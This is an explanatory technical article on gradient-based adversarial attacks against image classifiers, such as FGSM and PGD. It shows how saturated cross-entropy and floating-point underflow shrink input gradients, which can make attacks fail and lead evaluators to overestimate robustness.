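# Small Loss Gradients at Well-Fitted Examples: Their Effect on Adversarial Attacks and on Judging Robustness

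## How gradient-based attacks work and what they measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest possible step in an 8-bit image, and the image-recognition network GoogLeNet then classified it differently. Attackers usually find such changes by computing the gradient of the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient is how much the loss changes in response to a small change in each pixel, and attackers shift every pixel in the direction that increases the loss.

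Researchers also measure robustness by running these attacks on a test set and counting the examples the model still gets right. Both the attack and the measurement depend on the gradient. On examples that a model fits well, the loss is close to zero and its gradient is usually tiny, so an attack can make little progress even if the model is easy to fool, and readers can mistake that failure for robustness.

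### The classifier, its loss and the attacker's budget

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and computes one raw score for each of K classes. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

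The usual loss for training a classifier is cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the true class y. It is near 0 when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y goes to 0.

A classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, so its answer is correct when the logit gap, the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, is positive. An attacker wants to push this gap below zero, but most attacks instead raise the loss, which tracks the gap only loosely. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct answer, because the true class's probability p_y then exceeds one half. If the loss is above log 10 (about 2.30), p_y is below one tenth, so some other class must have a higher probability and the answer is wrong. At losses between those values, the answer can be right or wrong.

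An attacker with no limits could replace the whole image, so the definition of an adversarial example has to limit the change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines x′ as an adversarial example for x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. A value of ε means little without a norm, which is a way of measuring distance. Under the maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

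*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, sets the budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The budget has to be small enough that the true class stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an earlier paper claimed 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, although an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square.

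Real attackers do not have to keep their changes within a norm bound, and Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited". They defend it by arguing that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

### Two gradients of the same loss

The loss depends on the input x and also on the model's parameters, or weights, θ. It therefore has two gradients. Training uses the parameter gradient: it holds the examples fixed and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attack uses the input gradient: it holds the weights fixed and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. Mądry and colleagues put both into one formula, which describes the training of a robust model:

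minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training first attacks each training example, which is the inner maximization in the formula, and then updates the weights on the altered examples as part of the outer minimization.

The same distinction applies to the phrase "loss surface", which can mean the loss as a function of the input, with the weights fixed, or the loss as a function of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, the surface over the inputs has 3,072 dimensions, one per colour value, while the surface over the weights can have millions. Much of the writing on "flat minima" concerns the surface over the weights. Attacks depend on the surface over the inputs, so "loss surface" means that one from here on unless stated otherwise.

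### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss as a linear function of the input near x. If the attacker adds a perturbation η, the loss then changes by the sum, over all pixels, of η_i times the i-th component of the input gradient. Under the maximum norm the attacker can choose each η_i separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The best choice is the full ε, with the sign of the gradient component:

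x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

They also use this sum to explain why such small changes do so much damage. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step changes the output by εmn. For a fixed budget ε, this change grows with the size of the image. With an image of 150,000 values and an ε of 0.007, the output changes by about 1,000 times m.

Under the Euclidean norm the steepest allowed step points along the gradient itself, scaled to the length of the budget:

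x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as "Fast Gradient L2". Both steps discard the gradient's length and use only its direction, which the sign step approximates coarsely.

A single step relies on the linear picture holding across the whole budget, which for a neural network it often does not. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), describe FGSM as a method built for speed, not for finding the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

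x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^(t), y)) )

For a Euclidean budget, the attack steps along the normalised gradient instead of its sign. Π denotes projection, which returns the point to the budget whenever a step leaves it. Under the maximum norm, projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value, and under the Euclidean norm it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it ascends the loss, which is the same as descending the negative loss. Implementations usually start at a random point inside the budget. The attack library *Torchattacks* (2020), for example, adds uniform noise to the image. A careful evaluator repeats the attack from several such points.

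### One step by hand

Take an image of two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.3), and a classifier with two classes, A and B, whose logits are z_A = 3x₁ and z_B = 4x₂. For this image, z_A is 1.8 and z_B is 1.2, so the logit gap is 0.6 and the softmax gives A a probability of 0.646. The true class is A, so the classifier is correct, with a loss of 0.437.

With two classes, a small rise in the logit gap lowers the loss by p_B (here 0.354) times that rise. Increasing the first pixel raises the gap at a rate of 3, and increasing the second lowers it at a rate of 4, so the input gradient is 0.354 × (−3, 4), or about (−1.06, 1.42). The gradient's signs are (−, +), so FGSM with a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from the first pixel and adds 0.1 to the second, which moves the image to (0.5, 0.4). The logits become 1.5 and 1.6, so the gap is −0.1 and the classifier predicts B. The loss rises to 0.744.

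With a budget of 0.1 in the Euclidean norm, the attack steps along the gradient divided by its length, (−0.6, 0.8), and reaches (0.54, 0.38). The logits there are 1.62 and 1.52. The loss has risen to 0.644, but the gap is still positive, at 0.1, so the answer is still A and the attack has failed. In this case the failure is conclusive, because the logits are linear in the pixels and no perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 can lower the gap by more than 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM likewise finds the worst-case perturbation within its budget for logistic regression, the simplest linear classifier. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of their logistic regression model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

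The factor 0.354, the probability of the wrong class, sets the length of the gradient in this example. Both kinds of step cancel it.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says the main reason to study this setting is to test against worst-case adversaries. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model and tries them on the target, which works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. A gradient-free attack uses only the target's outputs. Square Attack, for example, tries random changes to the input and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error.

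An evaluator with white-box access has the model's weights and can use gradients, but can also run a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, and sometimes should. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks under the name AutoAttack. Square Attack was the strongest of the four on models for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

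### A successful attack is a proof and a failed one is not

When an attack succeeds, anyone can check that the input it found is within the budget and that the model gets it wrong, regardless of how the attacker found it. A claim of robustness covers every input within the budget, but an attack tries only a small number of them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that an attack that finds nothing cannot guarantee that there is nothing to find, because a stronger attack might succeed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for the same reason. They calculate that even a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

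True robust accuracy, in the definition Croce and colleagues use, is the share of examples that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for the usual norms, even for a single-layer network, so it is impractical for large models. Papers therefore report the share of examples that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack, and call that robust accuracy. This figure is an upper bound on the true one, because every example the attack succeeds on is vulnerable and some of the others may be too.

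Mądry and colleagues' results for one adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 show the bound falling. Only the attack differs between rows.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 random starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% |

Bounds from different attacks can be combined, because an example counts as broken if any one attack breaks it. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 defence whose accuracy without any attack was 79.28%. The four attacks separately left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, and together they left 18.50%. Together, they therefore broke more than three quarters of the images the model had classified correctly, while the third attack alone broke none of them.

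Certified methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. The lower bound is often far too low, but occasionally the two nearly meet: one MNIST model keeps 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and has a verified lower bound of 93.32%. Few models have a certificate that tight. For the rest, the measured accuracy is only as reliable as the attack, and published evaluations have often overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic models from published defence papers and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one, with a gap of more than 10 percentage points for 13. Overestimates continued after Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) counts 13 later defences whose robustness turned out to be overestimated.

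A failed attack is still some evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five examples and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 model. AutoAttack, which also includes a gradient-free attack, lowered the model's published robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 model in the same comparison kept 89.48% accuracy when an improved version of PGD maximized the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% when the same algorithm maximized a different loss. A reader could not tell this from the 89.48% alone. Such a failure can come from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless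 to an attack even though adversarial examples exist within the budget.

A model with tiny input gradients therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the small gradients make the attack fail, which is not obvious when the sign step and the normalised step both discard the gradient's length. The second is whether the small gradients are evidence that the model is robust. If they do make the attack fail, that would be a reason to distrust them as evidence of robustness.

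## Why the loss gradient is small on examples the model fits well

In the two-pixel example, the input gradient was the probability of the wrong class times the gradient of z_B − z_A. Cross-entropy produces a gradient of this form for any classifier and any number of classes. As the probability of the right class approaches 1, the probabilities of the wrong classes approach zero, and the gradient usually does too.

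### The formula and its bound

Written in terms of the logits, cross-entropy is

L = −z_y + log( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) )

Differentiating with respect to the input gives the form that Croce and Hein use:

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so each wrong class can take over its share p_i of the first term:

∇ₓL = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓ(z_i − z_y)

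Each term in the loss gradient pushes the input towards one wrong class, weighted by the probability the model already gives that class. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) regroup this sum by rank in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. The first term then contains the gradient an attacker needs to close the logit gap, which is the gradient of the runner-up's logit minus the true class's logit. Its coefficient is 1 − p_y, and no later term has a larger one.

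Since the weights p_i add up to 1 − p_y, the triangle inequality bounds the length of the whole gradient:

‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ (1 − p_y) · max_{i≠y} ‖∇ₓ(z_i − z_y)‖

Because L = −log p_y, the first factor equals 1 − exp(−L), which depends only on the loss and is never larger than L. If an example has a loss of 0.001, its input gradient is at most a thousandth as long as the gradient of the steepest logit difference.

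With two classes, 1 − p_y is 1/(1 + exp(gap)), where gap is the logit gap.

| Logit gap | 1 − p_y | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Beyond a gap of about 5, each additional unit divides the factor by roughly 2.7. Adding more classes makes little difference. With ten classes, the factor is at most nine times larger, or 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ at a gap of 10, which happens when all the wrong classes tie for second place. Saturation is the state at the bottom of the table, where p_y is so close to 1 that changing the logits hardly changes the loss.

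The second factor in the bound, the steepness of the logits, does not depend on the loss, so a model whose logits change sharply with the input can have a small loss and still a sizeable gradient. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured input gradients in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, a study of membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a given example was in a model's training set. Training images with p_y between 0.90 and 0.95 had a mean input-gradient norm of 1.09, and those with p_y between 0.98 and 0.99 had a mean of 0.82. In the second group, 1 − p_y is about five times smaller, but the mean norm is only a quarter smaller, so the logits must have been steeper around those images.

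They also ran an attack in reverse, altering held-out images to make the model more confident in the true class. In the same two groups, the altered images had mean gradient norms of 0.73 and 0.49, at least a third lower than those of the training images. So two images with the same p_y can have quite different gradients.

Steeper logits cannot make up for deep saturation, though. The most confident of these images have a p_y of 0.99, which with two classes means a logit gap of 4.6. A model would need logits about 200 times steeper to have the same loss gradient at a gap of 10, and about 5 million times steeper at a gap of 20.

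### Why training drives the logits up

Cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite logits. Even after a model classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by scaling up its logits.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier is trained on separable data, gradient descent with a small enough step sends every example's logit gap to infinity. Data are separable if some weight vector w* classifies every training example correctly. Each example's contribution to the training gradient then has a negative inner product with w*, so the contributions cannot sum to zero at any finite weights. Gradient descent still brings the gradient towards zero, but only by letting the weights grow without limit.

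After t steps, the weights have grown in proportion to log t, while the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t. For a linear classifier with two classes, the length of the input gradient is 1 − p_y times the length of the weight vector, and these correspond to the two factors of the bound. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the weights roughly double and 1 − p_y falls about a thousandfold, so the gradient shrinks even though the logits get steeper. Soudry and colleagues prove the same logarithmic growth of the weights for more than two classes, on almost all separable data sets.

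Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, obtained a similar result for a large family of neural networks. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^D for some fixed D. Networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, and D is then the number of layers. Lyu and Li show that the norm of the weights grows as (log t)^(1/D). The output scales with the D-th power of that norm, so the logits again grow as log t.

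Lyu and Li's theorem applies only once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, and for ReLU networks it assumes infinitely small training steps. It therefore describes an idealised late stage of training. In an experiment on MNIST, they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, and after 9,000 epochs (passes through the training data) the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, much lower than classifiers reach in practice.

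Soudry and colleagues found the same trend in a more ordinary run, in which they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last weight layer rose from 13.6 to 27.54, while the training loss fell from 0.1 to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Since 1 − p_y is at most the loss on each example, the average of 1 − p_y over the training set was also at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ at epoch 4,000.

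### The weight gradient and the input gradient

The first layer of a network connects the weight gradient, which training shrinks, to the input gradient. If that layer is fully connected, it computes h = Wx + b, and the rest of the network sees the input only through h. Write δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The chain rule then gives

∇_W L = δxᵀ

∇ₓL = Wᵀδ

The matrix δxᵀ has the norm ‖δ‖ · ‖x‖. If the weight gradient of an example vanishes and x is not zero, then δ must be zero, and so is the input gradient. In general,

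‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W L‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) derives this link for the gradient of a network's output, and *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) states the corresponding inequality. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) extends it to layers after the first.

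The two-pixel classifier has a single layer, with 3 and 4 on the diagonal of W. The difference between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, δ, is (−0.354, 0.354). The weight gradient has norm 0.34 and the image has norm 0.67, so the bound on the norm of the input gradient is 4/0.67 × 0.34, or about 2.0. The actual norm is 1.77.

The link fails for an all-black image, with every pixel at zero, because the weight gradient is then zero whatever δ is. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) uses the same link and has to exclude zero inputs for this reason. The link can also fail for a convolutional first layer, which applies the same weights at many positions. Its weight gradient is a sum over those positions, and the terms could cancel while δ is not zero. Nor does a zero input gradient imply a zero weight gradient, because Wᵀδ can be zero when δ is not. The formula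 with the p_i has none of these exceptions because it makes no assumption about the layers.

The training gradient can vanish even when the gradients on individual examples do not. Gradient descent stops when the weight gradients average to zero over the training set, and individual gradients can cancel in that average. Suppose a training set contains the same image twice, labelled A once and B once. A two-class model does best by giving each class a probability of one half, and the two weight gradients are then exactly opposite. Neither copy has a small input gradient, because each is half as large as the gradient of the logit difference. Soudry and colleagues' argument rules out such cancellation in the separable linear case, because every example's gradient has a component in the same direction. In other cases, convergence of training is weak evidence about the input gradient at a particular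 image, and the loss at that image is better evidence.

The gradient of the logit gap does not contain the factor 1 − p_y, so saturation does not affect it. *ImpMIA* (2025), another work on membership inference, uses the norms of an example's loss gradient and logit-gap gradient, both taken with respect to the weights, as baseline scores. Training drives the loss-gradient norm towards zero on the examples the model fits.

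### Training that stops short of saturation

The argument so far concerns cross-entropy without any penalty on the weights. Changing the loss or adding a penalty can stop the logits from growing.

Squared loss reaches its minimum at finite outputs. Suppose a network learns to output 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The input gradient of half the summed squared errors is Σᵢ (z_i − t_i)∇ₓz_i, where z_i is the output for class i and t_i is its target. This gradient also vanishes at a perfect fit, but only as the square root of the loss. For example, a loss of 0.0001 allows an error vector of length 0.014. If the output for the true class has overshot its target, raising it further increases the loss, so an attack that follows the gradient can make the classifier favor the correct class more strongly.

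However, an attacker can use a different loss from the one the network was trained on. If the ten outputs are exactly 1, 0, …, 0, the network fits the example perfectly in squared loss. But when the attacker puts those outputs through a softmax, p_y is only 0.23, so the cross-entropy loss is far from saturated.

Label smoothing keeps the cross-entropy loss but sets the true class's target probability below 1. In a common version with ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The smoothed loss is lowest, and its gradient is zero, when the model's probabilities equal these targets. This happens at a logit gap of log 91, or about 4.5, and any larger gap increases the loss. An attacker would use ordinary cross-entropy, for which the factor 1 − p_y is still 0.09 at this gap, about 2,000 times the factor for two classes at a gap of 10.

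Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared norm of the weights. At the minimum, the penalty's gradient exactly cancels the sum of the training examples' loss gradients. Those loss gradients therefore cannot all be zero unless the weights are, so some examples cannot fully saturate. How close they get depends on the strength of the penalty, and a weak one still allows large gaps between the logits.

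Adversarially trained models are usually less confident too. The logit gap is smaller at the attacked images they train on than at the originals. If a network cannot classify all the attacked images correctly, larger logits increase the loss on those it gets wrong, so training limits their size. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classifies fewer than half of the test images correctly under attack, so it is far from separating the classes across the whole perturbation budget. If a network did separate them on its training set, training would push its logits up as it does for an ordinary network.

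### Training examples and test examples

The gradient formula does not depend on whether an image was in the training set. A held-out image with the same probabilities and logit slopes as a training image has an input gradient of the same size, so whether gradients are small on unseen images depends on how well the model fits those images.

The gradient need not be small on held-out images that the model misclassifies. Some other class is at least as probable as the true one, so p_y is at most one half and 1 − p_y is at least one half. Further training increases the loss on these images. In Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, even though the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. This hardly matters for measuring robustness, because an image that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure before any attack.

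A model often fits the held-out images it gets right nearly as well as its training images. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022) finds that most held-out examples have losses about as small as those of training examples. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) computed seven summary statistics of the input gradient for each image, including its Euclidean norm and largest entry, and fitted a logistic regression to tell training images from test images. Guessing would score 50%. The table covers only correctly classified images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

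| Data set and network | Mean p_y, training | Mean p_y, test | Accuracy of telling them apart by input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.81% | 99.75% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.08% | 97.98% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 99.97% | 98.77% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 94.15% | 90.88% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 99.96% | 94.67% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 83.99% | 81.85% | 52.1% |

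For five of the six networks, the gradients barely separate the two groups. The exception is the DenseNet on CIFAR-100, which classified 99.98% of its training images correctly but only 82.83% of its test images. Its mean 1 − p_y was 0.04% on correct training images and 5.33% on correct test images, more than a hundred times as high. For the DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the mean was also about 40 times as high on correct test images, yet the gradients barely separate the two groups. A minority of less confident test images probably accounts for most of that difference.

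The networks in the table are old, and more recent work does not quite repeat the comparison. Gao and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that held-out images tend to have larger gradient norms than training images. But they themselves compare training images with altered held-out images, at matched confidence, so their results do not show how much gradient norms differ between training images and unaltered test images in a current model.

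*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) argues that training pushes its own examples away from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, so a small change to such an example hardly affects the output. Rezaei and Liu's measurements give this little support. For the DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where the gradients differed most, the average distance to the boundary was 52.8 for correctly classified training images and 53.3 for test images. By this estimate, the training images had smaller gradients but were no further from the boundary. The estimate is crude because they found the boundary by following the normalised loss gradient, and they acknowledge that a more accurate method might reveal more.

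*TIER* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with the boundary argument. Its experiment ranks an image's pixels by how strongly they affect the logit, replaces the top-ranked ones with the image's mean intensity and records how far the model's prediction moves. When the experiment replaced between 10% and 40% of the pixels, predictions changed more sharply for training images than for test images, which the paper attributes to brittle, memorised features. Replacing even a tenth of the pixels is a much larger change than the usual perturbation budgets allow. The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, so it can be tiny there even if the model's output changes abruptly further out.

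## When a small gradient stops an attack

The factor 1 − p_y can make the input gradient extremely small, but FGSM and PGD use only its direction. In exact arithmetic, PGD therefore takes the same step whether the gradient's size is 10⁻³⁰ or 1.

Multiplying both logits of the two-pixel classifier by 100 gives z_A = 300x₁ and z_B = 400x₂. Every image keeps its predicted class, but the classifier becomes far more confident. The image (0.6, 0.3) now has logits of 180 and 120, a logit gap of 60 and a probability for B of about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. Its input gradient is about (−2.6, 3.5) × 10⁻²⁴. The signs are still (−, +), so FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves the image to (0.5, 0.4) as before, where the logits are 150 and 160 and the classifier predicts B.

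With more than two classes, larger logits also change the gradient's direction, because they shift its weight from the other wrong classes to the runner-up. The gradient then points closer to the direction that closes the gap between the top two logits, which is usually the direction an attacker wants.

Experiments on ordinary image classifiers support this. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) ran 20 steps of PGD with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 against a standard ResNet-18, and its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set fell from 94.46% to 0.00%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) ran a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 on a model without adversarial training. The loss climbed quickly and robust accuracy ended near zero. A good fit does not normally protect a model from PGD, so when it seems to, something else must have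 gone wrong.

### Attacks that depend on the gradient's length

Some attacks use the gradient's length as well as its direction. Gupta and Ajanthan, for example, define PGD for a Euclidean budget with steps equal to the unnormalised gradient times a step size. On the scaled two-pixel classifier, a step size of 0.01 would move the image by 4.4 × 10⁻²⁶, and at that rate the attack would need about 2 × 10²⁴ steps to move it by the full budget of 0.1. In 32-bit arithmetic the image would not move at all, because neighbouring numbers near 0.6 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart and adding anything much smaller gives 0.6 again. A larger step size could fix this for one image but not for a whole test set, because the logit gap varies between images and, in a saturated model, each extra unit of gap divides the gradient by about 2.7.

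Other attacks add a penalty for the size of the perturbation δ, and minimise ‖δ‖² − c · L(x + δ) for some constant c. Near the scaled classifier's image, the penalty and the loss balance when δ has length c × 2.2 × 10⁻²⁴, so with c = 1 the attack stays where it started. For them to balance at a length of 0.1, c would have to be about 5 × 10²². But close to the decision boundary the loss gradient is about 250 long, and with such a large c the penalty would have no effect there. Normalising the step does not help, because it rescales both terms together. Carlini and Wagner's attack has this general form, but uses a loss built from logits.

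Adam, an optimiser that people often use in place of plain gradient steps, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. It adds a small constant to the divisor, 10⁻⁸ by default, to avoid dividing by zero. For an entry that stays at g from step to step, the update is the learning rate times

g / (|g| + 10⁻⁸)

A gradient entry of 10⁻⁶ gives 99% of the full step, one of 10⁻⁸ gives half, and one of 10⁻¹⁰ gives 1%. The size of Adam's steps therefore barely depends on the gradient's size until the gradient gets close to the constant, and below that the steps shrink in proportion to the gradient.

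The normalised Euclidean step has a similar weakness. Software squares every entry to compute the gradient's length, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of anything below about 3 × 10⁻²³ becomes zero. For the scaled two-pixel classifier, the computed length is zero even though both entries of the exact gradient are nonzero. Implementations often add a small constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero, and the step then shrinks as Adam's does. A sign step does no squaring, so it can still work where a normalised step fails.

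### What computer arithmetic loses

The sign step doesn't change an input value whose gradient entry is exactly zero, because the sign function returns 0 for 0 (Yu and Xu, 2023, *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*). If every entry is zero, PGD leaves the image unchanged and computes the same zero gradient at the next step, so running it for longer has no effect.

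In exact arithmetic, the softmax probability p_y is always below 1. But a 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so the representable numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Once p_y is close enough to 1, the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and 1 − p_y becomes zero. With two classes, this happens at a logit gap between 16.6 and 17.3, depending on the order of the operations.

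The probabilities of the wrong classes stay above zero at much larger gaps, because representable numbers are far denser near zero than near 1. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number with full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Subnormal numbers extend below that to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, with fewer significant digits the smaller they get. A wrong class's probability reaches that limit only at a gap of about 103.

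For gaps between 17 and 103, the computed gradient is therefore nonzero but wrong. It lacks the true class's term, −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y, but keeps the wrong classes' terms, so the attack's steps are computed to raise the wrong classes' logits but not to lower the true class's.

This is enough to make PGD fail on the scaled two-pixel classifier. At the starting image the gap is 60. The first pixel affects only z_A, so its computed gradient is zero, while the second pixel's is still about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴. The gradient signs are therefore (0, +) instead of (−, +). FGSM moves the image to (0.6, 0.4), where the logits are 180 and 160, so the classifier still predicts A. PGD also fails, because the gap is still 20 when the second pixel reaches the edge of the budget. At that gap, 1 − p_A still rounds to zero and the first pixel does not move. With the logits multiplied by 50 instead of 100, the gap would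 have dropped to 10 by then, the first pixel would have started to move, and PGD would have succeeded.

In a real network almost every pixel affects every logit, so losing one term usually changes the gradient's direction without setting half of its entries to zero. In a two-class network whose logits are roughly opposite, such as 18 and −18, the lost and surviving terms move the image in much the same direction, so losing that term has little effect.

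Yu and Xu traced the complete disappearance of the gradient to underflow, in which a result too small for the number format becomes zero. Yu and colleagues later put the thresholds at logit gaps of 16.6355 for 16-bit numbers, 103.2789 for 32-bit numbers and 744.4401 for 64-bit numbers, where exp(−gap) equals the smallest subnormal number in each format. It is a coincidence that 16.6 also appears in the 32-bit rounding of 1 − p_y. The smallest 16-bit subnormal number happens to be 2⁻²⁴, which is also the spacing of 32-bit numbers just below 1.

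### Rounding errors before the gradient disappears

Yu and colleagues also bound the relative error in the computed gradient. They take the term that closes the logit gap and divide the largest possible truncation error, u, by its size:

relative error ≤ u / ‖(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ(z_r − z_y)‖

Here z_r is the runner-up's logit, and u is 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻²³ or 2⁻⁵² for 16-, 32- or 64-bit arithmetic. If the gradient of the logit difference has length 1, the bound in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.3% at a gap of 10 and 39% at a gap of 15. The table gives the logit gaps at which each problem begins, for two classes and the same gradient length.

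| Number format | Error bound reaches 100% | Wrong class's probability becomes subnormal | Underflow to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 6.9 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 15.9 | 87.3 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.0 | 708.4 | 744.4 |

The bound assumes that the truncation error is the same size no matter how small the number is. This is reasonable for 1 − p_y, because software computes it by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. But the assumption greatly overstates the error in the wrong classes' probabilities, which keep their full relative precision until they become subnormal. The first column of the table is therefore a worst case, and an attack can still succeed far beyond it.

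Most classifiers do not get near the 32-bit underflow threshold, a logit gap of 103. Even at the end of Soudry and colleagues' long CIFAR-10 run, the mean training loss corresponded to a gap of only about 10. The hardest examples dominate that mean, so many individual gaps were probably larger, but a gap would have to be about ten times that size to reach the threshold.

Yu and Xu measured the gaps for three defended CIFAR-10 models. In two of them, no gap was above 10. In the third, which uses a defence based on neural level sets, gaps reached the thousands and most exceeded the 32-bit threshold. Croce and Hein had already examined this defence and found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero on the images it classified correctly.

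Yu and colleagues attacked the level-sets model, which classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. After 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, it still classified 79.12% correctly. When they rescaled the logits inside the loss to keep the arithmetic accurate, the same number of steps reduced its accuracy to 40.12%. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 models they tested in the maximum norm, the same change lowered robust accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points.

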